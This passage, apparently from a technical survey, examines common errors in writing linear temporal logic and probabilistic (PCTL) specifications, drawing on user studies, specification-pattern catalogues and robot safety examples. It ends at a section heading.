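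Errors about time steps often came from the English word "and". Some participants wrote x ∧ y for "x and then y", which needs x ∧ X y. Neither formula implies the other, so the mistaken one accepts some runs it should reject and rejects some it should accept. The table's example is a bracketing error. The requirement is that a guard stays locked until the blade has stopped, and that the all-clear sounds then or later. With F clear outside the brackets, the formula accepts a run in which the all-clear sounds only while the blade is still turning.

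### Exactly once

Greenman and colleagues found that the most persistent error among experts involved a prompt in which the red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. A typical wrong answer was F(red ∧ X G ¬red). Suppose that an infusion pump must give exactly one dose and an engineer writes F(dose ∧ X G ¬dose). The trace {dose}, { }, {dose}, { }, …, with no more doses after the second, satisfies this formula because it only requires a dose that no other dose follows. The formula therefore accepts any number of doses as long as there is a last one. The correct version, ¬dose U (dose ∧ X G ¬dose), also forbids doses before the last one.

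People who make this error seem to think that F picks out the first state where something happens and checks the rest of the formula there. Four of the researchers' wrong formulas reflected this idea, as did the answers of twelve students in round 2 and three in round 4. Greenman and colleagues also found the error in a published robotics paper.

In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues later collected the formulas that participants had written for this prompt and listed eight different wrong ones. Some are too weak, but G(F red → X G ¬red) ∧ F red is far too strong. It requires F red to be true in the first state, which forces the light to be off from the second state onwards. The light must therefore be on in the first state, although the prompt explicitly allowed it to be off then.

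Greenman and colleagues' catalogue mistakenly describes G(red) U (¬red), a common wrong answer with one operator too many, as unsatisfiable. Under their own definition of U, the left side does not matter if the right side is true in the first state, so every trace that starts with the light off satisfies the formula. If the light starts on, the formula fails, because the light would have to stay on forever and also turn off at some point. The formula is therefore equivalent to ¬red, which constrains only the first state, so an automatic test for unsatisfiable formulas would not flag it.

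Notation caused some errors too. Students in round 2 used Electrum, a language that replaces LTL's letters with English words, including "after" for X. Some of them used "after" to join two clauses, as in English, and wrote formulas like "red after (not red)". Electrum treated the space between two terms as an "and", so it accepted these formulas but gave them a quite different meaning. One of them required the light to be both on and off in every state. The board that maintains Alloy, the language Electrum builds on, agreed to make such formulas a syntax error, and the course renamed the operator "next_state".

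### The second study

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reported five more surveys. Three covered both ordinary LTL and LTLf, a version for traces that end. Finite traces suit missions and logs that end, but the last state causes new difficulties. In LTLf, the operator X requires a next state to exist, while a separate operator, "weak next", does not.

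On an infinite trace, the formula G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) requires the light to blink forever once it has come on. A finite trace satisfies the formula only if the light never comes on, because whenever the light is on, it must be on again two states later. Seven answers missed this, including one from a symposium on LTLf. A typical answer explained the blinking and added that the trace must have at least three states.

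Beginners also misunderstood X in ordinary LTL. For "Red cannot stay on for 3 states in a row", eleven answers had the form G(¬X X X red), apparently because the beginners thought three Xs cover three states. Three Xs refer only to the state three steps ahead, so this formula requires the light to be off in the fourth state and every later one. It therefore accepts {red}, {red}, {red}, { }, …, which the prompt forbids, and rejects { }, { }, { }, {red}, { }, …, where the light is on for only one state.

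The table gives the share of wrong formulas in each group.

| Group | Preparation | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|
| UK computer science students, 2023 | Lectures on LTL and LTLf | 38 of 180 (21.1%) |
| UK computer science students, 2024 | Lectures on LTL and LTLf | 45 of 180 (25.0%) |
| Symposium on LTLf, 2023 | Own expertise | 32 of 95 (33.7%) |
| US embedded-systems students, first survey | Textbook only | 41 of 62 (66.1%) |
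| US embedded-systems students, second survey | Textbook and a lecture | 76 of 120 (63.3%) |

The symposium's experts and the UK students took the survey under different conditions, so the results don't show that the experts know less. The students did it as homework, after a lecture on LTLf and an earlier exercise on LTL. The attendees had 15 minutes during a conference, with no reminder of how LTLf works. Ten of the 24 respondents finished in that time and eight later in the conference. The other six finished later that spring and may have been colleagues of attendees. Only eleven respondents claimed to know LTLf. Each respondent also received two of the five writing prompts at random, so some may have had a harder selection. The US students answered different questions from everyone else, and their second survey was harder than their first.

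People in the groups that covered both logics had to give a formula for each, so one misconception could produce two wrong answers. For example, 24 answers to the "exactly once" prompt had the flaw described above, but they came from only 14 people. Eight of the 24 answers came from the symposium.

The five surveys together produced only two reasonable variants this time, so ambiguous prompts cannot explain these rates. But the coders could not identify the cause of many wrong answers. Nine of the symposium's 32 wrong formulas fitted no category or contained too many errors to classify.

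Results also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Prasad, Austen and colleagues looked at three prompts from the two studies, including the one about "exactly once", and found that participants with LTL training got only 43.3% of formulas for these prompts right in the first study and 44.0% in the second.

### How the tests differ from engineering work

Participants in both studies formalised sentences that somebody else had written, about lights or a toy locomotive, rather than requirements of their own. They had no system to build and faced no consequences if they were wrong. Working from someone else's sentence could inflate the error rate, since people can misread it but already know what they want from their own system. The short prompts, however, tend to lower the error rate. Greenman and colleagues suspect that longer formulas about realistic systems would reveal many more problems.

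The participants also had little help from software. In round 2, the instructions told students to check only that their formulas were valid Electrum, although some may have used its other features. Engineers can run a model checker, but that mostly exposes formulas that are too strong. If an engineer believes that a machine may restart once the detector loses sight of a person, they may build the machine that way and also write G(person → stop). The machine then satisfies the formula, so the model checker finds nothing wrong. Greenman and colleagues give this as a reason to study people's understanding separately from their use of tools.

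### Teaching against specific misconceptions

Greenman and colleagues cite education research suggesting that explaining a subject correctly is often not enough to remove a misconception. They used their catalogue to build the LTL Tutor, a free website that uses multiple-choice questions instead. According to *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025), the website generates a random formula, translates it into English by fixed rules, and then alters the formula to produce wrong options that each match a known misconception.

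The requirement that whenever the engine is on, the headlight must be on then or later is written G(engine → F headlight). A learner who tends to forget "always" might choose engine → F headlight. Another option, F(engine → headlight), uses "eventually" in place of "always". It is almost useless as a requirement because any trace in which the engine is off in even one state satisfies it. After a wrong choice, the tutor shows the learner a trace on which the chosen and correct formulas differ. Once the learner has made five errors, it describes their most likely misconception and explains why it is wrong. It also gives them more formulas with the operators they find difficult.

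By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23.4% of them wrongly. Errors about "always" were again the most common, making up 28.7% of the wrong answers. The overall error rate is much lower than the 47% for students in the first study, but this does not show that the tutor works, because its users choose from a list instead of writing formulas, and some of the questions are about traces. The fixed rules can produce English that hardly anyone could understand. For example, they turn F(n → G z) into "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". Some of the errors are therefore probably due to the wording of the questions.

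So far, there is little evidence that this kind of teaching reduces errors. Prasad and colleagues report no comparison of learners before and after using the tutor, or with people who learned another way. In *Eventually, Understanding*, they model the chance of a correct answer from the learner, the difficulty of the formula and the number of questions already answered. This can show whether people improve as they answer more questions, but not whether the attention to misconceptions causes the improvement, since practice with ordinary questions might help just as much. Many users are also taking a course, which could also explain any improvement.

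The US students in the second study come closest to a before-and-after test. They took two surveys and had a lecture on LTL in between, but did not use the tutor. Wrong answers fell from 48.4% to 39.2% in reading and from 27.2% to 19.9% on traces, but only from 66.1% to 63.3% in writing. The second survey was harder, so the real improvement may have been larger. However, the number of respondents dropped from 31 to 24, and the weaker students may have left.

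Lu and Krishnamurthi (2024), in *Identifying and Correcting Programming Language Behavior Misconceptions*, tested a similar tutor for programming languages in several settings and concluded that it "appears to improve understanding". That tutor teaches people to predict what a program will do, which is closer to judging a trace than to writing a formula, and LTL users make most of their errors when writing formulas.

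## Writing with templates instead of raw logic

An engineer who copies a ready-made formula can't forget its "always" or confuse the two kinds of until. In the late 1990s Matthew Dwyer and colleagues collected more than 500 specifications from verification work and used them to create a catalogue of templates called property specification patterns. The user picks a template, fills in propositions and gets a formula. Gallegos, Ochoa and colleagues report in *A Property Specification Tool for Generating Formal Specifications* that three of the templates covered 80% of the collection.

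### Patterns and scopes

The user chooses a pattern and a scope. The pattern sets what must or must not happen. Absence means that p never happens, response means that s follows every p, at once or later, and precedence means that p does not happen until s has. The scope sets the part of the run where the pattern applies, including the state that starts that part but not the state that ends it. These are the formulas for the three patterns in *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, with lower-case letters for the propositions.

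| Scope | Absence of p | s responds to p | s precedes p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globally | G ¬p | G(p → F s) | ¬p W s |
| Before r | F r → (¬p U r) | F r → ((p → (¬r U (s ∧ ¬r))) U r) | F r → (¬p U (s ∨ r)) |
| After q | G(q → G ¬p) | G(q → G(p → F s)) | G ¬q ∨ F(q ∧ (¬p W s)) |
| Between q and r | G((q ∧ ¬r ∧ F r) → (¬p U r)) | G((q ∧ ¬r ∧ F r) → ((p → (¬r U (s ∧ ¬r))) U r)) | G((q ∧ ¬r ∧ F r) → (¬p U (s ∨ r))) |
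| After q until r | G((q ∧ ¬r) → (¬p W r)) | G((q ∧ ¬r) → ((p → (¬r U (s ∧ ¬r))) W r)) | G((q ∧ ¬r) → (¬p W (s ∨ r))) |

The catalogue also has universality (p always holds), existence (p happens at least once) and patterns for longer chains of events.

Consider a requirement, slightly shortened, from Mondragon and Salamah (2005), in *Supporting Documentation for the 2003 SPS-Prospec Experiment*. From the time a train applies maximum braking to the time it stops, it must not enter a closed gate. Something must not happen, so the pattern is absence, with *gate* for p. The rule covers only part of the run, which starts with *brake* and ends with *stopped*. That leaves two possible scopes, and the English "from … to" fits both:

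- Between: G((brake ∧ ¬stopped ∧ F stopped) → (¬gate U stopped))
- After … until: G((brake ∧ ¬stopped) → (¬gate W stopped))

Suppose the brakes fail and the train runs through the gate without ever stopping, as in {brake}, {gate}, { }, …. The "between" formula accepts this, because F stopped is false throughout and the rule never applies. The "after … until" formula, which has the scope given in Mondragon and Salamah's answer key, rejects it. The two menu entries are similar, and somebody who picks "between" by mistake gets a rule that doesn't protect the gate when the brakes fail.

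### How much templates helped in Vienna

In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language* (2019), Czepa, Amiri and colleagues tested whether people write better specifications with templates. They randomly assigned 215 computer science students at the University of Vienna to one of three languages: LTL, Dwyer's templates, or an event processing language. In the event processing language, the user lists the sequences of events that change a rule's status, for instance from satisfied to violated. The students were introduced to their language a week ahead and could bring notes. They had 90 minutes to formalise, on paper, five sets of compliance rules about bank loans, stomach surgery and renovation work involving lead paint. The surgery rules required a screening before any operation, one of two surgical techniques but not both, and a nursing period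 afterwards.

The table shows the mean scores for semantic correctness, or how well the answers captured the meaning of the rules. Czepa and colleagues had excluded eight participants, for example because they gave up or answered in a different language.

| Participants | LTL | Templates | Event language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's course | 28% | 50% | 38% |
| Master's course | 31% | 47% | 50% |
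| A year or more of industry work | 31% | 49% | 44% |

The last row covers 59 of the same students, from both courses. Students did better with templates than with LTL in every row, and the difference was always statistically significant and large. The advantage of templates over the event language was statistically significant only in the bachelor's course.

These scores include partial credit, so they do not show what share of the formulas were correct. Three of the experimenters graded every answer independently and discussed large differences until they agreed. If every answer in a group captured half of what a rule meant, the group would score 50% without producing a single correct specification. The 28% for LTL therefore should not be compared with the error rates that Greenman and colleagues found, which are based on marking whole formulas right or wrong.

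The languages differed less on syntax, which was graded separately. The bachelor's students averaged 57% on syntax with LTL and 69% with templates. LTL users therefore fell behind mostly on meaning, and a parser cannot detect errors in meaning.

The participants' confidence hardly reflected these results. Among those with industry experience, 38% of the LTL group agreed that their answers were correct, against 34% of the template group and 42% of the event-language group. In the master's course, the figures were 46%, 51% and 44%. Only among the bachelor's students was the template group significantly more confident than the LTL group, mainly because fewer of them thought their answers were wrong (22% against 37%). The LTL users with industry experience were about as confident as the template users while scoring 18 points lower, though only 7% of them found the language easy to apply. Subtracting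 the scores from the confidence figures would not measure overconfidence, because the scores include partial credit and the confidence figures are shares of people.

*On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) reports two earlier experiments with 216 participants that tested reading. Participants were asked whether a given specification had a given truth value on a given trace. Templates were again the easiest and LTL the hardest. This makes it less likely that the template group in the writing experiment did better merely because it had less to write.

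Even the best group, students who had notes in front of them, averaged only 50%. The rules came from laws, hospital procedures and earlier studies, so participants could have misread them, and most participants were probably not native English speakers. They also had no tool to test their specifications against examples.

### A wrong formula for "unless"

Czepa and colleagues explain the difference between syntax and meaning using the rule "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened". They give ¬a2 U a1 as a correct formalisation.

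On the trace { }, …, neither activity happens. The rule holds because activity 2 did not happen, but the formula is false because U requires a1 to be true at some point. In a bank, a1 might be the risk evaluation and a2 the signing of the contract. If the customer withdraws the application before either happens, a checker using this formula reports a violation although nobody did anything wrong.

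Replacing U with W gives ¬a2 W a1, which accepts the trace and still forbids activity 2 before activity 1. This is Dwyer's template for global precedence, so a student in the template group who wrote "activity 1 precedes activity 2" got the right formula without needing to know that there are two kinds of until. The experimenters wrote their LTL by hand and made one of the standard mistakes in Greenman and colleagues' catalogue.

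Both formulas accept {a1, a2}, …, in which the two activities first happen in the same state, but "already" could mean that activity 1 must come strictly earlier. The formula for that stricter reading is ¬a2 W (a1 ∧ ¬a2).

The rule was an illustration, not one of the five tasks, so the mistake does not show that any score is wrong. But if ¬a2 U a1 were an answer key, a program that tested answers for equivalence with it would reject the correct formula and accept answers with the same mistake. Human graders can recognize correct answers that differ from the key, and Czepa and colleagues did look for answers like that. This protects a student who wrote W, but a grader who also thinks U is right won't catch a student who wrote U. Several of the tasks require one activity before another, so if the graders gave full marks for U there, LTL's true score is lower than 28% to 31% and the advantage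 of templates is larger.

### Choosing the right template

Because the formulas are fixed in advance, the main risk is picking the wrong one. Prospec, a tool from the University of Texas at El Paso, is meant to reduce this risk by asking the user a series of questions that lead to a scope and a pattern. Its developers compared it with Dwyer's website in 2003. The participants were students, researchers and instructors from three American universities who had used neither tool. After a 30-minute tutorial, each of them specified five requirements with one tool and five with the other, in random order. Gallegos and colleagues report that participants got more patterns and scopes right on average with Prospec, but do not say how many more.

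A pattern's name can be misleading. One of the ten requirements is that a list must remove all its elements before it can be deleted. "Before" suggests the precedence pattern, which gives ¬deleted W empty. But a new list is normally empty, so the first state satisfies this formula, which then imposes nothing afterwards. It accepts {empty}, { }, {deleted}, …, where the program fills the list and then deletes it without emptying it. Mondragon and Salamah's answer key instead forbids deletion after the list is non-empty until it is empty, which amounts to G(deleted → empty).

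Mondragon and Salamah checked the answer key against test cases and adjusted the grading when an unexpected answer turned out to be equivalent. For example, seven people got credit for choosing universality where the key had absence, because they had also negated the proposition.

Another entry in the key is wrong all the same. The requirement is that a paging process run if the system has less than 2 MB and more than 1 MB of free memory. The key starts the scope when free memory is below 2 MB and ends it when free memory is no longer above 1 MB. With *low* for the first condition and *critical* for the second, its formula is

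G((low ∧ ¬critical) → (paging W critical)).

If memory recovers to 3 MB, the scope is still open, because memory never became critical. The formula therefore rejects the trace {low, paging}, { }, …, in which paging stops after the recovery, even though the requirement no longer applies. The plain formula G((low ∧ ¬critical) → paging) matches the requirement. A participant who managed to express that with a global scope would have been correct, even though their answer differed from the answer key.

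Gallegos and colleagues' own demonstration of Prospec has a more dangerous flaw. A fictional engineer, Jill, needs to formalise the rule that a recipient shall reject messages with invalid signatures, missing claims or unacceptable values. She picks the response pattern with a global scope, and Prospec returns

G((invalid_sign ∨ miss_claim ∨ unacceptable_value) → F reject).

The formula doesn't link a rejection to a particular message. In {invalid_sign}, {invalid_sign}, {reject}, …, two forged messages arrive and the recipient rejects one. This trace satisfies the formula, so a recipient can let any number of forged messages through as long as it always rejects another one later. Prospec shows sample traces so that users can check their intent, and Jill reviews them. Of the four traces printed with the example, one has two forged messages and no rejection, but none has two forged messages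 and a single rejection. The template works as defined, but using one proposition for all messages is a mistake that no question about scopes or patterns would reveal.

### Wrong formulas in the libraries

An error in a template spreads to every specification that uses it, but a library has a limited number of formulas, so testing all of them is feasible. Salamah, Gates and colleagues (2005) did this for Dwyer's catalogue and Prospec in *Verifying Pattern-Generated LTL Formulas*. They gave the model checker Spin a program with exactly one run, varied which propositions were true in which state, and compared Spin's result for each formula with the result expected from the template's description. They found several errors in both libraries.

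The test records in *Supporting Documentation for the SPS-Prospec Case Study* (Salamah and Gates, 2005) include Prospec's formula for the absence of p before r, F r → ¬(¬r U p). This formula is too strong. The scope excludes the state in which r first holds, so p may be true in that state. If r is *ready* and p is *blade*, the trace { }, {ready, blade}, … should pass. Prospec's formula rejects it because ¬ready U blade is true at the start, while Dwyer's formula, F r → (¬p U r), accepts it. Twelve of the tests on Prospec's absence pattern failed, and p and r coincided in all twelve.

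Dwyer's formula for precedence after q, G ¬q ∨ F(q ∧ (¬p W s)) in the table above, has the opposite fault. Salamah, Roach and colleagues (2009), in *An Experiment to Evaluate an Approach to Teaching Formal Specifications*, define the scope as starting at the first q. Suppose that after power-on (q), the blade must not run (p) until the controller has checked the guard (s). The trace {on}, {blade}, {on}, { }, … breaks this rule because the blade runs after the first power-on without a check. The formula still accepts the trace, because F requires the rule to hold from only one power-on, and it holds from the second, after which the blade never runs.

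Greenman and colleagues found the same mistake about F in the incorrect formulas for "exactly once". The correct formula is ¬q W (q ∧ (¬p W s)), which applies the rule from the first q.

The fault is easy to overlook. In *Formalization and Verification of Property Specification Patterns*, a thesis devoted to finding inconsistencies in the catalogue, Bryndin (2010) describes this formula as consistent with a scope that starts at the first q. Bryndin describes the formula for existence after q, which has the same structure, in the same way. The description is correct for existence, because anything that happens after a later q also happens after the first, but it is wrong for precedence. Bryndin's proofs cover precedence only with the global scope.

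A less dangerous error affects the pattern in which s and then t must follow p. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* gives G(p → F(s ∧ X F t)) for the global scope but G(q → G(p → (s ∧ X F t))) for "after q". The second formula lacks an F before s, so it requires s in the same state as p and rejects the trace {q}, {p}, {s}, {t}, ….

In other cases the description is too ambiguous to tell whether the formula is wrong. Bryndin gives the example of existence between q and r when q occurs twice. Suppose a brake test must take place between a request to enter a machine cell and the unlocking of its door, and somebody presses the request button again after the test: {request}, {test}, {request}, {unlock}, …. The catalogue's diagram shows a single interval that starts at the first request and contains the test. The formula starts a new interval at every request, and it rejects the run because the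 second interval contains no test. For the "after … until" version of this pattern, Salamah and Gates expected in their test plan that Dwyer's catalogue would accept such a run and Prospec would reject it, but the formula in Dwyer's catalogue rejects it too. A safety engineer may well want the stricter behaviour here, but one who relies on the diagram will not know that the formula provides it.

Even a correct template can produce a wrong formula if the user fills a blank with something more complicated than one proposition. Salamah, Gates and colleagues, in *Verification of Automatically Generated Pattern-Based LTL Specifications*, discuss a rule that a delete button may become active only after the user has logged in as an administrator and then opened the main window. The template for the existence of p before r is G ¬r ∨ (¬r U (p ∧ ¬r)). Here r is *delete*, and p is the sequence admin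 ∧ X(¬window U window). Direct substitution gives

G ¬delete ∨ (¬delete U (admin ∧ X(¬window U window) ∧ ¬delete)).

This accepts {admin}, {delete}, {window}, …, where the button becomes active before the window opens. The sequence counts as true in the state where it begins, so the template is satisfied at the login, provided the window opens at some later time. The template's ¬delete applies only to that first state. Salamah and colleagues therefore wrote new templates that carry such a condition through every step of a sequence, which for this rule produces

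¬(¬(admin ∧ ¬delete ∧ X((¬window ∧ ¬delete) U (window ∧ ¬delete))) U delete).

The new formula rejects the bad trace, but it is too complicated for most users to check by reading it, so they have to trust the people who wrote the template.

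## Requirements that include probabilities

A robot whose camera sometimes misses an obstacle cannot satisfy a rule that it always stops in time. For such systems, engineers often state how likely the right behaviour must be. LTL cannot express these requirements, so probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a standard choice.

Tools check PCTL formulas against a probabilistic model of the system. The simplest such model is a discrete-time Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to every other state in one step. Kwiatkowska and Parker define PCTL's main addition, the operator P, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*. A state satisfies P≥p[ψ] if a run starting there satisfies ψ with probability at least p. In PCTL, each temporal operator must appear directly inside its own P. The larger logic PCTL* allows any LTL formula inside P.

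In Kwiatkowska and Parker's worked example, a run succeeds if it reaches a state labelled b without first passing through one labelled a. From one state, the next step leads to success with probability 0.8, to failure with probability 0.1, and otherwise back to the same state. The probability x of eventually succeeding from there therefore satisfies x = 0.1x + 0.8, so x = 8/9. The initial state leads to this state with probability 0.9 and otherwise to failure, so its probability of success is 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. The initial state therefore satisfies P≥0.8[¬a U b], which requires a probability of at least 0.8, but violates P>0.8[¬a U b], which requires more than 0.8.

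"With probability 1" is also weaker than "on every run". From another state in the example, a run stays in that state with probability 0.3 and moves to b with probability 0.7. A run could stay there forever, but the probability of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × … = 0. The state therefore satisfies P≥1[F b], although the LTL formula F b fails on that run. The two requirements are equivalent for rules that can only be broken within a finite number of steps, because every finite sequence of possible steps has a positive probability.

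### Choices that the model leaves open

When some probabilities are unknown, a Markov decision process can leave the corresponding choices open. Kwiatkowska and Parker write that these choices can represent an unknown environment, the order in which parallel components act, or a controller's decisions. According to *The P operator*, in the manual for the widely used probabilistic model checker PRISM, a probability bound must then hold for every possible way of making the choices.

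When a model leaves a condition unspecified, a probability requirement and the one with the opposite bound can both be false, so an engineer who sees one fail can't conclude that the other holds. Suppose a robot stops within two steps with probability 0.999 on a dry floor and 0.98 on a wet one, and the model doesn't specify which floor the robot is on. The formula P≥0.99[F≤2 stop] means that the robot stops now or within the next two steps with probability at least 0.99. It is false because the minimum probability is 0.98. But P<0.99[F≤2 stop] is also false, because the probability on the dry floor is 0.999.

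If the model leaves the weather open, the right test is the worst case, which is the minimum probability of meeting the requirement. If it leaves open a choice between two braking methods, the engineer may only want to know whether one of them is good enough, which depends on the maximum probability. PRISM can compute both, as Pmin and Pmax, but the engineer has to know who or what will make the open choice.

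### One requirement, three robots

Consider the requirement "whenever an obstacle appears, the robot stops within two steps with probability at least 0.99". It could mean that, with probability 0.99, the robot handles every obstacle in the whole run:

P≥0.99[G(obstacle → F≤2 stop)]

It could also mean that the chance of stopping is at least 0.99 from each state with an obstacle:

P≥1[G(obstacle → P≥0.99[F≤2 stop])]

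The per-run formula needs PCTL*, because it has F inside G with no P between them. The per-obstacle formula is ordinary PCTL. The requirement could also mean that the robot must handle, on average, 99% of the obstacles it meets. PCTL has no operator for this, but for runs with at most one obstacle, PRISM can compute the probability of meeting an obstacle and stopping, then divide it by the probability of meeting one.

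| Robot | Per run | Per obstacle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets 100 obstacles per run and handles each with an independent chance of 0.99 | Fails (0.37) | Holds | Holds (0.99) |
| Meets one obstacle per run, with probability 0.005 on a ramp, where its chance of stopping is 0.5; never fails elsewhere | Holds (0.9975) | Fails | Holds (0.9975) |
| Meets an obstacle in one run out of 200 and never stops | Holds (0.995) | Fails | Fails (0) |

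The first robot fails the per-run rule because 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. To pass, it could miss at most about one obstacle in 10,000. If it met obstacles forever with the same chance of failure each time, its probability of handling them all would be zero, so a per-run rule makes little sense unless the run ends at some point, such as when a shift is over.

The ramp is the more worrying case for safety. Somebody standing there has a 50% chance of being hit, yet this still satisfies the per-run rule because few runs involve the ramp. Dividing the number of successful stops by the number of obstacles in a test log would also hide the problem.

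The model violates the per-obstacle rule only if it has a separate state for the ramp. An engineer could simplify the model by merging the ramp and floor states into one obstacle state, from which the robot stops with probability 0.9975. Every sequence of obstacles and stops would keep the same probability, and the per-run result wouldn't change, but the model would now satisfy the per-obstacle rule.

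### Where the probability goes in the sentence

Mavridou and colleagues had to choose between such readings when they added probabilities to FRETISH. Putting the probability at the start of the sentence would apply it to the whole rule, as in the per-run formula. They rejected this partly because a rule whose condition rarely occurs could then pass even if the response always failed, as with the third robot. Putting the probability directly before the response would apply it only to "stop", which is either true or false in a given state, so the probability would be 1 or 0 and the figure of 0.99 would have no effect.

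They put the probability before the time limit, so it applies to each obstacle separately. Their case study is a runway-monitoring system from the aerospace company RTX, and one of its rules has this form: P≥1[G(incursion → P>0.9999[F≤10 detected])]. The English original requires detection "before 10 time units", but the formula also allows detection at exactly 10.

Under a second rule, if something enters the runway during automatic take-off mode, the system must detect it at the next time point with probability above 0.99. The generated formula has (X detected) ∧ ¬last inside P, where "last" marks the mode's final state. Mavridou and colleagues explain this as requiring detection at the next point "unless" the current one is the last, but "unless" usually means (X detected) ∨ last. The version with ∧ is false whenever the incursion comes in the mode's final state, even if the system detects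 it at once. If the mode has a 2% chance of ending at each step, the formula inside P can't be true with a probability above 0.98, so a perfect detector would fail the requirement.

Mavridou and colleagues found mistakes in their own work, despite their experience with formal logic. In an early version, a rule for a particular mode had no effect if the mode never ended. They caught this with a program that generates small random Markov chains, works out whether each should satisfy the sentence, and compares the answer with PRISM's result for the formula. They used more than 7,000 chains.

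According to its published description, this program multiplies the probabilities along each successful path and compares each product with the bound. This is puzzling because P refers to the sum over all successful paths. Suppose a robot stops after one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise after two. P≥0.99[F≤2 stop] is true because the two paths' probabilities add up to 1, but each path has a probability of only 0.5. If the program works as described, its expected result would be "false", and it would report an error in a correct formula.

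### Units, time limits and nested thresholds

A failure probability means little unless the requirement says whether it applies per hour, per day or per demand. A 1% chance of failure per hour adds up to about 21% over a day if the hours are independent, and converting a per-demand limit to an hourly or daily one requires knowing how often demands occur. PRISM's *Property specification* gives the example P<0.1[F≤100 num_errors > 5], which requires the chance of more than five errors in the first 100 time units to be below 10% but doesn't limit errors after that.

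According to PRISM's *Syntax And Semantics*, the tool by default reports whether a formula holds in the model's initial state. P≥0.99[F≤2 stop] on its own therefore covers only the first two steps after the robot is switched on. The formula is missing an "always", a familiar error in requirements without probabilities too.

The "2" in F≤2 counts steps in a discrete model. If an engineer refines the model from steps of 100 milliseconds to steps of 10 without changing the formula, the robot's time limit shrinks from 200 milliseconds to 20. In a continuous-time Markov chain, where events occur after random delays, the 2 is elapsed time. Engineers usually write properties of those models in a related logic, continuous stochastic logic (CSL).

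Nested probability thresholds are easy to misjudge. P≥0.9[F P≥0.9[F docked]] can hold when the chance of docking is below 90%, though it seems to require at least that. A robot satisfies it if it reaches a corridor with probability 0.9, docks from there with probability 0.9, and is otherwise lost. Its overall chance of docking is then 0.81. Each state either meets the inner threshold or fails it, so a corridor with a 0.89 chance of docking is treated the same as one with no chance.

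The outer probability bound in the per-obstacle formula has a similar effect. If that bound is P≥0.99 instead of P≥1, the robot with the bad ramp satisfies the formula, because it reaches the ramp in only 0.5% of runs.

The same formula can also mean different things in different notations. In the LTL notation used above, F alarm ∧ stop would mean that the robot is stopped now and the alarm sounds at some time. PRISM reads it as F(alarm ∧ stop), which means that at some time the alarm sounds while the robot is stopped. PRISM reports an error for some ambiguous combinations, but accepts this one.

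### Which probabilistic requirements people write

*Specification patterns for probabilistic quality properties* (Grunske, 2008) extended templates to probabilities. Its catalogue, ProProST, has eight patterns and an accompanying restricted English. Grunske based the catalogue on 152 properties from academic examples and 48 from real avionics, defence and automotive systems. *Aligning Qualitative, Real-Time, and Probabilistic Property Specification Patterns* (Autili, Grunske and colleagues, 2015) later combined such patterns with the ordinary and real-time ones.

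Mavridou and colleagues collected 391 requirements from Grunske's survey, papers that cite it, a public benchmark and the RTX case study. Their extended FRETISH can express 334 of them. Five forms account for 69.8% of those.

| Form | Requirements |
|---|---|
| No condition; response within a time limit | 84 (25.1%) |
| No condition; response eventually | 70 (21.0%) |
| When a condition becomes true; response within a time limit | 39 (11.7%) |
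| No condition; response holds until something else | 25 (7.5%) |
| Whenever a condition is true; response within a time limit | 15 (4.5%) |

More than half of the 334 requirements are therefore simple statements about a run from its start, with no separate per-run and per-obstacle readings. The 54 that have a condition and a time limit, like the obstacle rule, can be read either way. FRETISH could not express 57 requirements, only eight of them because of how probabilities were nested. Most of the others needed time intervals or combinations of temporal operators that the language lacks.

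The published examples may be simpler than industrial practice. Only 3 of RTX's 21 requirements used one of the five common forms. Seven of the 21 applied only in certain modes of operation, compared with 7 of the other 313 requirements. The industrial partner was surprised that modes were so rare in the literature, since control software has many of them. Papers that cite Grunske may also have copied his templates, which would make those forms look more natural than they are.

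Requirements for robots often contain no threshold. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2024), in *Mission Specification Patterns for Mobile Robots*, gathered 51 quantitative requirements from research papers and built a catalogue of 22 patterns. Some of the requirements are for the shortest time or the highest probability of success, so a formula for them has to be a query that returns a number or an optimal plan. One requires a robot to "reliably transfer information" without specifying how reliably. Another has a clearer unit, requiring the robot to achieve its mission "in 95% of mission executions".

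Menghi and colleagues tested the catalogue on 21 later requirements. It could express 20 of them, and their tool translated 15 of those into a version of PCTL that also handles quantities such as time and energy. They found no single logic that covers all 22 patterns. These results show how much the catalogue can express, but they don't measure how often its users pick the wrong template.

### An unmeasured error rate

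No known experiment has tested how well people read or write formulas in PCTL, CSL or similar probabilistic logics. Experiments with people are scarce for formal specifications of any kind. *STL* (2023), a study of signal temporal logic, criticises the field for assuming, without testing, that people can interpret specifications.

The RTX case study comes closest to measuring how accurately people formalize these requirements. Mavridou and colleagues spent about 30 hours in discussions with the industrial partner, who knew formal logic, to confirm that the formulas for 21 requirements had the intended meaning. That is nearly an hour and a half per requirement. They do not report how many formulas they had to change. The partner thought the tool would make PCTL* accessible to typical engineers, but warned that conditions and modes need a deeper understanding than a novice's intuition provides.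 These are opinions, and one of the tool's developers is an RTX employee.

The error rates found for LTL may not apply to PCTL. Both have "until" and "always", so people may well confuse them in the same ways. But PCTL also requires a P before each temporal operator, which could prevent some mistakes and cause others.

An experiment could not simply reuse the traces from Greenman and colleagues' tests of LTL. Both the per-run and the per-obstacle rule allow some failures, so a single run in which a robot hits an obstacle violates neither. Participants would need to see small Markov chains or tallies from many runs. They could first choose which robots they would accept from a set like the three in the table, and then write a formula. A model checker could test whether the same robots satisfy the formula, so each formula would be checked against its writer's own judgement. A second group could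 formalise the same sentences without the probabilities, to separate the difficulty of probability from the difficulty of temporal logic. The participants should include engineers who set such limits at work, and these engineers should write at least some requirements for their own systems.

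## Judging whether a specification keeps a robot safe

Projects usually rely on review to catch specification errors. To decide whether a formula is good enough, a reviewer other than its writer has to work out which behaviours it allows and whether any of them is dangerous.

### Thresholds and deadlines in one formula

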